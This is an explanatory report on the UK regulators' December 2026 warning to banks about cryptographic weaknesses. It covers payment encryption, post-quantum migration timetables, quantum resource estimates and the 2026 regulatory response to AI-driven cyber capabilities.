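# The UK financial regulator's December 2026 warning to banks about AI and cryptography

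## The cryptography banks use and the British bodies that oversee them

On 1 December 2026 Katharine Braddick, chief executive of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), told Parliament's Treasury Committee that British banks and insurers should have contingency plans for weaknesses in their cryptography. Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) attributes the concern to recent research in which AI systems had advanced the mathematics behind attacks on encryption, including four papers that the AI developer Anthropic had published the day before.

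The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety and soundness of banks and insurers. Cryptography uses mathematics to keep data secret, reveal tampering and prove who sent a message. Strictly speaking, encryption is only the first of these, though news reports tend to use the word for all three. Nothing in Anthropic's four papers lets anyone read or forge payments that banks handle today. Two days after the hearing, however, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's technical authority on cyber security, confirmed a separate discovery about algorithms "currently in use", as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026).

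### One payment, from phone to settlement

When a customer of a British bank uses its app to send £200 to a friend at another bank, the app connects to the bank's server over the internet, where outsiders can copy or alter traffic. To protect the traffic, the app uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. A TLS connection opens with a short exchange of messages called the handshake.

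During the handshake, the phone and the server agree on a secret key without sending it. *Quantum-readiness for the financial system* (Auer, Dodson and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes the usual method, elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman. Both sides start from the same public point G on a curve. The phone picks a secret number a and sends the multiple aG, and the server picks b and sends bG. Each side multiplies what it receives by its own secret number, so both arrive at abG and derive the key from it. An eavesdropper sees G, aG and bG, but working back from aG to a should take too long to be practical.

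The phone also has to check that it is sharing the secret with the bank and not an impostor. The server sends a certificate, a small file in which a trusted organisation confirms, with its own digital signature, that a particular public key is the bank's. Because anyone can copy a certificate, the server also signs part of the handshake with the matching private key to prove it holds that key. The phone checks both signatures.

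The two sides then use the key they have just agreed to encrypt everything they send, including the £200 instruction, with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a much faster method. Many banking apps also sign the instruction with a key in the phone's security chip, which gives the bank evidence that it came from a registered device.

The bank checks the customer's balance and passes the payment to Faster Payments, the British system that moves ordinary transfers between banks within seconds. A directly connected bank must have a settlement account at the Bank of England and either build its own gateway to the central infrastructure or go through a technical supplier, according to *Faster Payments System Principles* (2026). Like the phone, these machines need proof of identity. Pay.UK, the company that runs the system, has offered certificates for this since 2017. Payment firms use them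 for secure access to Faster Payments and to Bacs, the older system that carries salaries and direct debits, according to *Enabling Scalable, Secure Payments*, a page by Pay.UK's supplier, Entrust.

Banks keep their most important private keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that produce signatures on request without releasing the key. The sequence below comes from *Project Leap* (2025), a BIS report on T2, which settles large payments between banks in the euro area, as CHAPS does in Britain.

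1. The sending bank's software writes the payment message and asks the hardware module to sign it.
2. The module returns a signature. The software puts it in the message header and sends the message to a network provider.
3. The network provider adds a signature of its own and forwards the message to the system's gateway.
4. Software at the gateway verifies the header signature. If the check fails, the gateway sends back an error and the payment stops there.
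5. If the check succeeds, T2 confirms that the certificate is still valid and settles the payment.

The British systems differ in detail, but large-value systems generally follow the same international standards. The friend's bank credits the account with the £200, and the two banks settle what they owe each other through their accounts at the Bank of England.

### What a bank would lose

That payment used two kinds of cryptography. AES is symmetric, meaning both ends use the same key to lock and unlock the data. It is fast enough for bulk traffic, but two parties who have never met need a way to share the key. Public-key cryptography solves that problem with a linked pair of keys, one that the owner publishes and one the owner keeps secret. It is slower, so systems use it only for agreeing keys and checking signatures. Besides elliptic-curve methods, the main example in finance is RSA, named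 after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman.

Public-key methods therefore handle only a small part of the traffic, but the security of everything after the handshake depends on them. An attacker who recovers the agreed key from the handshake can read the AES traffic without breaking AES.

If a bank could no longer keep its data secret, outsiders could read balances, payment histories, identity documents and merger plans. The bank might also breach data-protection law, and the data could not be made secret again, even after a repair. But payments would still reach the right accounts.

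Losing authentication, the proof of who sent what, would do more immediate harm. An attacker who could forge signatures could pose as the bank to its customers, or as one bank to another, and send payment instructions that pass every cryptographic check. The attacker could also sign malicious software so that a bank's machines accept it as genuine. Because of this danger, Auer and colleagues treat the problem as one of keeping services running as well as protecting data. Signatures also serve as evidence. Under Virgin Money's *public key infrastructure* terms, for example, businesses can sign instructions, messages and files with a private key and a certificate. If signatures could be forged, either side could disown what it had signed, and long contracts such as mortgages would be open to dispute.

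BIS argues that even brief uncertainty about the safeguards might lead institutions to pull liquidity out of markets that look exposed. It points to simulations in which disruption at one large participant blocks payments widely across the system. It also cites a Hudson Institute estimate that a quantum-enabled attack on Fedwire, the American counterpart of CHAPS, could cut US output by 10 to 17%. That estimate rests on a long chain of assumptions about an unprecedented event. The simulations are the better guide, because a large bank can drop out of a payment system for many reasons, with much the same effect on the others.

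Exposure also varies between services. For example, card networks use public-key methods for offline checks between a chip card and a terminal, but symmetric encryption for online authorisation.

### Three ways encryption fails

The most familiar failure is a software bug. In 2014 programmers found one, now known as Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, a widely used code library for TLS. It let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory, sometimes including private keys. The flaw was in OpenSSL's code, not in the mathematics of TLS, and the fix was ordinary but laborious. The library's maintainers corrected the code, and operators installed the new version and replaced any keys that might have leaked.

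A thief can also steal a key by breaking into a badly protected server or bribing an employee. The theft harms the key's owner and those who deal with that owner. The owner then cancels the certificate, generates a new key and keeps using the same cryptographic method. Stealing a certificate authority's key is more serious because the thief can issue convincing certificates in other people's names, but users can still stop trusting that authority and switch to another.

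A weakness in the underlying mathematics can't be fixed by correcting a supplier's code. Public-key methods rely on problems that appear to be hard, but nobody has proved that they are. RSA, for instance, is safe only while nobody has a fast way to split a very large number into its prime factors. If someone finds one, even correctly written RSA software will offer no protection, and a new RSA key won't help because the attacker can recover it in the same way. Banks would have to switch to another method, which both ends of a connection must support before either can rely on it. For a bank, those other ends include customers' phones, suppliers, payment systems and foreign banks.

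The weakness also affects every user of the method at once. A bank that patches promptly and guards its keys well is no safer than a careless competitor. Moving the work to a second data centre or supplier, the usual fallback in an outage, does not help if the backup uses the same cryptography.

Mathematical weaknesses vary widely in severity. Some make attacks easier, but longer keys restore the security margin. Others remain theoretical for years. Auer and colleagues give the history of SHA-1, a method for reducing a file to a short fingerprint that a signature can cover. It came into use in 1995, and researchers found weaknesses in the early 2000s. Its successor, SHA-2, has been available since 2002. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, which showed that the attack was practical. The US standards body NIST retired SHA-1 in 2022 and set the end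 of 2030 as the deadline for phasing it out, so the phase-out is still under way. Users had more than a decade between the first warnings and a working attack, with a replacement available for most of that time, whereas contingency plans are meant for cases with much less notice.

### Quantum computers and the methods meant to resist them

Financial authorities have mostly planned for the risk that a quantum computer will break the mathematics behind current cryptography. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *advancing a coordinated roadmap for the transition to post quantum cryptography* (2026), written for finance ministers and central bank governors, addresses this risk. It encourages coordinated replacement of vulnerable cryptography but sets no regulatory expectations.

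An RSA public key contains a large number, the product of two primes that only the owner knows. Multiplying the primes is easy, but at the sizes now in use, no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a useful time. The primes can, however, be worked out from a repeating pattern of remainders. When successive powers of 2 are divided by 15, for example, the remainders repeat every four steps: 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1. Simple arithmetic then gives the factors 3 and 5 from the length of that cycle. When the number has hundreds of digits, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can represent a combination of many values at once. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how to make those values interfere in a way that reveals the length of the cycle. A version of the same idea recovers the secret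 number a from aG, so it breaks elliptic-curve methods as well.

Existing quantum computers are too small and error-prone to do this at useful sizes. BIS cites a 2025 estimate by Craig Gidney that a machine with fewer than a million imperfect qubits could do it in under a week. In a 2024 Global Risk Institute survey, which Auer and colleagues quote, 27% of experts expected a machine that could break today's public-key cryptography within ten years, and half expected one within fifteen. The estimate and the survey both predate the AI results of late 2026.

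Symmetric encryption is less vulnerable to quantum attack. Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum search, needs roughly the square root of the number of steps it would take to try every key. For a 128-bit key, that would reduce 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴. Doubling the key length to 256 bits would bring the number of steps back to about 2¹²⁸.

Public-key methods need to be replaced altogether with post-quantum cryptography. The name misleads many readers. Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, explains in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies* that the methods run on today's devices, such as phones and laptops, and should resist attack even from a large quantum computer. Quantum key distribution is a different technology that sends quantum signals over special equipment and cannot by itself establish who is at the other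 end.

NIST issued its first post-quantum standards in August 2024. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing keys, and ML-DSA, for signing, and both depend on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, extended to hundreds of dimensions. If someone starts at a grid point and moves slightly off it, finding the original point is easy on graph paper. In hundreds of dimensions, no known method can find it in practice from an awkward description of the grid, at the sizes the standards use. Someone with secret information about the grid can find it easily, and a private key is roughly that information.

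ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose additional algebraic pattern lets a short description stand for a large grid. This saves space and time but may also help an attacker. Unstructured lattices are less efficient but may offer fewer avenues for attack, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by cryptographers who examined Anthropic's four papers.

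Even the efficient versions have larger keys and signatures than the methods they replace. In a comparison by Auer and colleagues at the same security level, an elliptic-curve public key is 32 bytes and a signature 64 bytes, while an ML-DSA public key is 1,312 bytes and a signature 2,420 bytes. In the T2 experiment, verifying a signature took an average of 209.9 milliseconds with a forerunner of ML-DSA and 28.1 milliseconds with the existing method. The testers stored keys in software files instead of hardware modules, so the times in live operation could be quite different, but a system that checks payments in real time will still need extra capacity.

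Banks have a reason to prepare before a large quantum computer exists. An attacker can record an encrypted connection today, including the handshake that sets up its AES key. If a later machine can recover the secret number from the handshake, the attacker can get the key and read everything the two sides sent. Specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". It matters most for data that stay sensitive for decades. A way to break the handshake on an ordinary computer would expose old recordings in the same way.

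Signatures mostly avoid this problem, because forging the signature on a payment that settled ten years ago gains an attacker little. The exceptions are signatures that must remain valid for years, such as those on long contracts, and signatures that devices will use to check software updates throughout their working lives.

In *Operationalising Post Quantum TLS* (2026), engineers first added post-quantum key exchange to the web server and gateway in front of an internal banking application, without changing the application. The RSA or elliptic-curve certificates stay in place until the surrounding certificate systems support post-quantum signatures. Recordings of the new connections are therefore harder to decrypt later, but the certificates that prove identity are as vulnerable as before.

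A hybrid scheme combines two methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker must break both. In a hybrid key exchange, the two sides typically run an older method, such as elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman, alongside a post-quantum one and derive a single session key from both results. *Quantum Computing for Financial Transformation* (2026) predicts that banks will use this arrangement during the transition.

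Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace one cryptographic method with another without redesigning the system around it. Without it, a bank may have to rewrite many applications instead of changing a component it has already tested.

Agencies disagree about hybrids. Auer and colleagues report that the French and German cyber security agencies want post-quantum methods used only in hybrid form where possible, since the new methods have had less scrutiny than RSA. The US National Security Agency does not require hybrids because it believes they add opportunities for error and may prolong the transition. A hybrid carries a somewhat higher risk of software bugs but protects against an unexpected mathematical attack on one of its methods. Whether it is worth using depends on how likely such an attack is. After reading Anthropic's papers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group encouraged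 hybrids and agile designs.

Payment systems may not be able to follow the advice quickly. The T2 testers wanted to try hybrid signatures, but the verification software accepts only one algorithm at that point in a message. So they tested post-quantum signatures alone, and had to build a separate component to verify them. BIS concluded that payment systems will have to become more agile before or during the migration.

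### Who oversees banks' cryptography in Britain

News reports of the December hearing, such as The Jerusalem Post's *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn*, attributed the warning to "Britain's financial watchdog", but Britain has more than one. These regulators can issue orders to banks, but they look to the NCSC on technical questions about cryptography, and the NCSC can advise a bank to change its cryptography but cannot order it to.

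- The PRA, which Braddick has led since July 2026, as Norman reported in *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul* (2026), supervises banks and insurers. In its annual report the Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) lists their safety and soundness among its priorities. It can make rules, vet senior executives, demand an independent review and require a firm to correct weaknesses. Its reach is wide: at Braddick's appointment hearing, in the transcript from UK Parliament, the MP John Glen put banks' share of household lending at 85%.
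- The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, and it covers many payment firms that the PRA does not supervise. It can make rules, fine firms and order compensation. In May 2026 the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury's *joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience* tied firms' defences against AI-driven attacks to existing rules on operational resilience, the ability to keep services going through disruption.
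- The Financial Policy Committee (FPC), also at the Bank of England, watches for risks to the financial system as a whole. It can make recommendations and can direct the PRA and FCA to use certain tools, but it cannot give orders to an individual bank. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* sets the committee's system-wide work on AI beside the PRA's supervision of single firms.
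- The Treasury, the finance ministry, proposes the laws under which the regulators work. It can also designate a supplier as a "critical third party", which brings the supplier's services to financial firms under the regulators' oversight. That power matters for encryption because banks run much of their technology on other companies' systems.
- The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes technical guidance and the national timetable for replacing today's public-key cryptography by 2035. In December 2026 the NCSC urged organisations to act in line with it, but the timetable is advice and a bank breaks no law by missing it.
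- The Treasury Committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines the work of the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA. It can summon witnesses, demand documents and publish recommendations, though it cannot change a rule. In January 2026, according to Claims Journal (2026), it called on the FCA to issue guidance on AI by the end of the year and wanted cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud brought under closer oversight.

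## The British plan for replacing encryption before quantum computers arrive

Britain's plan for replacing public-key cryptography before a large quantum computer arrives gave organisations about ten years, but it had to wait for American standards. NIST began looking for quantum-resistant methods in 2016 and opened 69 candidates to expert analysis, according to Cambridge Consultants' *Regulator and Industry Perspectives on the Current Plan for PQC Transition* (2025), a study for the British government. Besides ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards it issued in August 2024 included SLH-DSA, a signing method that uses no lattices. SLH-DSA relies for its security on hash functions, which are fingerprinting methods such as SHA-2. However, its shortest signature takes 7,856 bytes, more than three times as many as ML-DSA's shortest.

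Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Agency Publishes Post-Quantum Guidance For Firms* reported that the NCSC had advised organisations to use only implementations of final standards in operational systems. A British bank that followed this advice could therefore do little more than run trials until the standards became final in August 2024.

The NCSC published its roadmap on 20 March 2025. The announcement, *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration*, divides the work into three periods.

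- **To 2028:** organisations identify the cryptographic services that need upgrading and build a migration plan.
- **From 2028 to 2031:** they carry out the high-priority upgrades and refine the plan as post-quantum cryptography develops.
- **From 2031 to 2035:** they complete the migration for all systems, services and products.

A bank could therefore meet the 2028 milestone with only an inventory and a plan, while its payments still depended on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

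The announcement gives years without months, so its dates are ambiguous. Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026) takes 2031 to mean the end of that year. But it also reports that in December 2026 the NCSC urged organisations with critical infrastructure to prioritise migration work before January 2031, almost a year sooner. By that December, the FPC had also called on systemically important firms to move faster than the roadmap.

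The NCSC expected many smaller organisations to receive the new methods from their suppliers in ordinary upgrades, but warned that some larger ones would need planning and significant investment. According to Financial Institutions News' *New guidance on quantum-safe cryptographic practices*, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which British firms and authorities prepare for shared disruptions, followed with guidance for the financial sector in June 2025.

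### What a bank has to do

A bank starts by finding out where it uses cryptography. Cambridge Consultants warns that organisations often do not realise how much they rely on public-key methods. Web servers and apps are the obvious places, but backups, file transfers, cash machines, software updates and bought-in products whose code the bank has never seen also use cryptography. Staff scan network traffic to see which methods connections use, search source code, collect certificates and question suppliers. For each use they record the method, the key length, what it protects and who is at the other end.

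The bank then ranks its systems. A link that carries merger plans may rank high because the plans stay sensitive for years, and so may a key that signs payments, because a forgery would do immediate harm. Europol, the European Union's police agency, also wants financial firms to weigh the cost of each change and how far it depends on vendors, regulators and customers. A less important system is often easier to start with. A bank may care less about its website than its settlement link, for example, but Europol lists improving website confidentiality among the jobs firms can start now. The G7 Cyber Expert Group suggests using less critical systems as pilots.

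Much of the work then falls to suppliers. For many uses, the new cryptography is what the NCSC calls "just software" and arrives in an update from the provider. Owners of equipment that cannot take the update have to plan for its scheduled replacement. Cambridge Consultants found that many organisations depended on suppliers who were not yet prioritising the migration. A bank can include post-quantum support in its contracts and tenders, but it still depends on the supplier to develop it.

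Once a product arrives, the bank has to test it, since larger keys and signatures can overflow a message field, slow a busy server or cause a timeout. Laboratory tests will not find every problem, because some appear only when the bank exchanges messages with a real counterparty whose software comes from a different supplier.

The bank then runs old and new methods side by side for some years. A hybrid scheme, which uses both methods on every connection, is much more secure than a server that accepts either one. Such a server lets customers with old phones connect, but it also lets an attacker target the weaker method. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC recommended hybrid key exchange only as a "stepping stone", so a British bank that adopts it should expect to make a second change later.

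The last step is to switch off the old method, and for signatures nearly all the benefit comes only after this step. A bank that starts signing its payments with ML-DSA gains no protection against forgery while its counterparties still accept the old signatures, because a forger could still produce an old one. A payment system is therefore not safe until its slowest participants stop accepting them.

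### Why it takes years

Payment cards and terminals are an example of the problem. In an offline check, a shop's terminal uses a public key from the card network to verify a certificate on the card's chip. Terminals must support a new method before cards can rely on it. Shops or their payment companies control the terminals, while the cards come from banks worldwide and stay valid for years. Suppose replacing the terminals takes five years and a card lasts four. If banks wait for the last terminal before they issue new cards, the old method has to keep working for nine years. Cards that support both methods would let the two replacements overlap, provided the chips have room for the larger ML-DSA signatures.

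Certificates also have to be replaced in order. A phone accepts a bank's certificate because it already holds the "root", the public key of the authority at the top of the chain. Before the bank can switch fully to certificates with post-quantum signatures, the authority must create a new root and the makers of phones and browsers must distribute it. Phones that no longer receive updates will not get the new root, so the bank must decide how long to keep serving their owners and how much risk to accept.

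Hardware security modules also take time, because manufacturers have to add the new methods and usually put the changed device through independent certification before a bank will trust it with important keys. Cambridge Consultants says some dedicated encryption devices may lack the memory to run the new methods, in which case the bank has to buy replacements. The bank also cannot convert an RSA key into an ML-DSA key, so it has to generate new keys under supervision, distribute the public halves and get every counterparty to accept them.

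A payment network has to keep supporting the old encryption method until its operator, the banks and their software suppliers are all ready to replace it. Cambridge Consultants notes that such replacements have sometimes taken decades. A well-funded bank can finish its own preparations early and still wait years for the others.

### Mosca's rule

To decide when to start, planners often use a rule usually credited to the mathematician Michele Mosca, a quantum computing specialist. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years that migration will take, and z the number of years until someone can break the present method. Data are exposed if

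x + y > z.

In a hypothetical example, a bank's data must stay secret for 10 years, its migration will take 8 years, and a quantum computer will break the old encryption method in 12 years. Any data the bank sends under the old method in year 8 must stay secret until year 18, but an attacker who records them can read them from year 12, which is 6 years too early. Data sent in the first 2 years will no longer be sensitive by year 12, but anything sent under the old method between years 2 and 8 will be. To avoid any exposure, the bank would have to finish migrating within 2 years.

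If the last figure falls from 12 to 5, the shortfall grows to 13 years, and the attacker can use recordings from the past five years as well as everything the bank sends until it finishes migrating. In this case, an attacker could also forge the bank's signatures between year 5 and year 8, when the bank would still be running live services on a broken method.

For signatures on everyday payments, x is close to zero, so the bank only has to compare y with z. If y is 8 years, the bank has four years to spare when z is 12 years and is three years late when z is 5.

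At the other extreme, Cambridge Consultants reports that British financial firms must keep some customer data for up to 120 years. The duty to keep data does not always include keeping them secret. Where it does, no plausible migration satisfies the rule, and the bank can only migrate those data first.

The rule works as a planning tool only if someone can estimate z and revise the estimate in time. That is a reasonable hope for a quantum computer, because engineers have to build it and outsiders can follow at least the public projects as the machines grow. A mathematical method that runs on ordinary computers needs no construction period, so z can fall from many years to zero on the day someone discovers it, and nobody else will know if the discoverer keeps quiet. In the example, the bank would then face 8 years of work on services that an attacker could already forge, and even an instant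 migration would not protect the past 10 years of recorded traffic. No start date chosen under the rule helps in that case, so the bank needs a way to shorten y in an emergency or to keep essential services running without the broken method.

### How large a quantum computer would have to be

Even for quantum computers, z depends partly on mathematics. Researchers regularly publish estimates of how large a quantum computer would have to be to break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA whose public key contains a number 2,048 binary digits long. These estimates have fallen a long way, although nobody has built such a machine.

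Most of the qubits in such a machine would correct errors. Designers typically assume that one operation in a thousand fails, and the calculation needs billions of operations, so they combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. Better error correction can shrink the machine as much as a more efficient calculation can.

In 2019 the standard estimate for factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer was 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours, from *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019). *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) gave the estimate that BIS cites, under a million qubits running for less than a week, with the same assumptions about the hardware. The detailed count was 897,864 physical qubits, enough for about 1,400 logical qubits for the calculation plus working space, and Gidney rounded up for safety. Gidney saw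 no way to cut the number by another factor of ten under those hardware assumptions, which include a flat grid where each qubit connects only to its neighbours.

Several groups have since reached much lower estimates by changing the assumptions. In *The Pinnacle Architecture*, Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) estimated that fewer than 100,000 qubits would be enough at the same error rate and speed. They used a denser form of error correction that also requires qubits to connect over longer distances. Their result does not contradict Gidney's, because it assumes that manufacturers can build those longer connections.

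Individual atoms, held and moved by laser light, can make such connections more easily but work slowly. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that breaking an RSA-2048 key would take 97 days with about 102,000 atoms. The 10,000 in the title is a minimum size, and the smallest designs would take much longer to break RSA. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) estimates that two of the compact designs would take about 25 and 110 years to break one key.

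*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, October 2026) gives the lowest count for a short run, 22,593 qubits over 3.14 days. Most of the team works at Alice & Bob, a French company that develops "cat" qubits, a superconducting type that strongly suppresses one of the two main kinds of error. The estimate requires a qubit to go about 100 years without that error, far longer than anyone has measured. If a qubit goes only an hour without it, the machine needs extra protection and about 45,000 qubits.

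Work on Gidney's original type of machine has also continued. In November 2026, Sharma and Lau estimated that the calculation would take 2.66 days with just under a million qubits, or 16.2 hours with 3.18 million. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, published the same month, also reduced the computing resources needed, using a search guided by language models.

On comparable hardware, the estimated number of qubits needed has fallen about twentyfold since 2019. The drop from 20 million to 22,593 is nearly 900-fold, but much of that reduction depends on components that do not yet work as well as the designs require. All these figures are calculations. In March 2026, Cain and colleagues described the most advanced processors as having at most a few hundred physical qubits. Experimenters had trapped 6,100 atoms in one array but had not yet computed with them.

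Quantum computers may break elliptic-curve keys before RSA-2048, because elliptic-curve keys are shorter and take less quantum work to break. The phone in the earlier payment example used an elliptic curve. Cain and colleagues estimated that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key could take as few as 10 days with no more than about 26,000 atoms. Pappalardo and colleagues estimated about an hour with fewer than 30,000 cat qubits, though they analysed this case in less detail than RSA.

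Gidney did not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030. He still supported a draft NIST timetable that would discourage vulnerable methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035, because he preferred security not to be "contingent on progress being slow".

### The financial sector's schedule and readiness

In January 2026, the G7 Cyber Expert Group proposed similar dates for finance: 2035 as an overall target and 2030 to 2032 for the most critical systems. The NCSC's 2031 date for priority work falls within that range. The group sets out six phases, which firms may overlap or repeat: awareness, inventory, planning, migration, testing and continuous monitoring. The testing phase includes joint exercises across the sector, which the NCSC's short announcement does not mention. The group expects to revise its dates if the threat changes. It quotes a NIST warning that "this transition will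 certainly not be the last one required", and encourages firms to build in cryptographic agility while they are changing their systems.

The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, had already said in October 2025 that financial services must begin preparing now and not wait for quantum computers to arrive (GFMA, 2025).

Surveys suggest that many firms accepted the argument but had done little about it. The clearest figures come from the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA (2026), which surveyed 60 institutions between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that most understood the risk but had no clear roadmap. ID Quantique's *FINMA's Quantum Computing Guidance* reports that two-thirds expected quantum-related threats to affect them within seven years, but only 8%, or about five institutions, had a roadmap for quantum-safe encryption, and 72% had not started migrating. ID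 Quantique sells quantum security products and has an interest in alarming figures, though these are the regulator's. The figures don't show how British banks compare, but many large banks work across borders and depend on the same suppliers.

Cambridge Consultants studied Britain through 21 interviews and an online survey across five sectors, including finance. About half of the respondents expected the quantum threat to become real within ten years. The one financial regulator interviewed expected it in less than five, sooner than the energy, telecoms and transport regulators did. Respondents in finance and energy were more likely than others to be taking active steps, and financial organisations were already compiling inventories of their cryptography. But many organisations gave other cyber risks higher priority.

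These findings need some caution because the 21 interviews covered five sectors, with only a handful in finance, and ended before the NCSC published its dates. The government released the study only on 27 November 2025, alongside DSIT's *Perspectives on the plan for PQC transition* (2025), and some firms had probably made further progress by then.

In January 2026 the World Federation of Exchanges, the global association of exchanges and clearing houses, published *Regulatory Signals and Industry Perspectives on Quantum Computing Preparedness*. According to A-Team Insight's account of the report, many exchanges and clearing houses also ranked generative AI and general cyber resilience above quantum computing when deciding where to invest. At the time, quantum computing and AI looked like separate items competing for the same budget.

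The British respondents gave practical reasons for the delay. Cost was a leading concern in finance, specialists were scarce, and managers struggled to justify spending on a threat with no firm date. Regulators were reluctant to require particular algorithms while the field was changing quickly. Some organisations also hesitated to pay for post-quantum methods that might also prove breakable.

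## How AI became a resilience concern for British regulators, January to November 2026

MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Their report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), was published on 20 January after an inquiry of almost a year. *Financial services exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks* (Jones, 2026) quotes the MPs' finding that the three "are not doing enough to manage the risks" of AI in finance.

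The committee's recommendations mainly concerned financial firms' own use of AI. It wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests, which estimate how firms would cope with a severe shock. These tests would cover market turmoil set off by automated systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). The committee also wanted the FCA to issue guidance on how consumer-protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee. It asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year.

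Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the MPs' criticism in the Bank's reply on 1 April. She pointed to a regular survey of firms' use of AI, an industry forum, a series of roundtables and the PRA's decision to make AI adoption a supervisory priority for 2026. Much of this was monitoring and discussion, which is close to what the MPs had complained about. The Bank said its existing rules were flexible enough to cover AI and that it would take further action if the evidence justified it.

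Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable, but planned to add AI scenarios to the Bank's existing exercises, including its cyber tests, instead of running a separate exercise. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA had published their rules for critical third parties in November 2024, but the Treasury had not yet designated any.

In the reply, Breeden listed four areas in which the FPC was watching AI: firms' own decisions, financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers and, last, the changing cyber threat from outside the financial sector. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, the joint body of firms and authorities, had published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools, so that firms could test their defences. Breeden did not mention cryptography.

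### Claude Mythos Preview and the May statement

The emphasis soon shifted to cyber security. In the same month as Breeden's reply, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said he saw major cyber risks from Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). The model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find software flaws and work out how to exploit them with little human help. Anthropic gave access only to trusted organisations, which used it to look for flaws to fix.

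The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) records that by 22 May Anthropic had used the model to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. It had reported 1,596 of these, about 7%, to the maintainers of 281 projects. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, around 20 times its usual number. Banks use a lot of open-source software, often inside products they buy from others, so a flaw in one project may affect many banks.

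The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued their joint statement on 15 May. In the text on the FCA's website, they judged that the cyber capabilities of "frontier" models, the most advanced AI systems, already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, at greater speed and lower cost. They asked firms to act in five areas:

- **Governance:** boards should understand the risk well enough to direct spending, including on old systems that their makers no longer support.
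- **Vulnerabilities:** firms should find, rank and repair flaws faster and in larger numbers, with automation where it is suitable.
- **Suppliers:** firms should know which outside applications, code libraries and services their networks contain, and be ready to repair flaws that others find in them.
- **Protection:** firms should control access, secure their networks and data, and consider automated defences that can keep pace with AI-driven attacks.
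- **Recovery:** firms should be able to restore services quickly after an attack.

The authorities said in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. They were drawing together existing rules and advice, so banks had no new legal duty on 16 May.

The authorities did not mention cryptography in the statement either. Their advice on protection assumes that the encryption underneath works.

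### Bailey's argument in July

The FPC gave its full assessment in the July Financial Stability Report, published on 7 July (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report*, 2026). Two days later, Bailey explained the reasoning in a letter to Meg Hillier, the chair of the Treasury Committee, who had written on 25 June to ask about frontier AI and cyber security (Bailey, 2026).

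1. AI models can now carry out long software tasks. They can write code, use tools and recover from their own errors, and an attacker needs the same abilities to find and exploit a flaw.
2. Banks depend on complicated systems and often buy them from the same suppliers. A flaw in a shared component can therefore expose many banks at once.
3. As people find more flaws, firms have to install more repairs in less time. This raises the risk of errors and outages even if nobody attacks.
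4. Attackers still faced practical limits in July 2026.
5. Those limits might not last, so firms should prepare for attacks that are faster, larger and more complex.

The evidence for the first step came largely from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to complete a reverse-engineering task, which involves working out how a program operates without its original code. A human expert takes about 12 hours to do the same task. The latest models had also broken into both of AISI's simulated company networks, which no earlier model had done. Bailey noted that Mythos was no longer the only model with such abilities.

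Repairing more flaws can also cause more disruptions. Someone has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, judge how serious it is, find every system that contains it and assign it to the right team. That team then has to write or obtain the repair, test it and install it on systems that customers are using. Suppose a bank installs 20 urgent repairs a month and one repair in 200 disrupts a service. It will have a disruption about once every ten months. If the number of repairs rises twentyfold, as Mozilla's did for a month, the bank will have two disruptions a month even if the quality of its work stays the same, and more if it hurries the testing.

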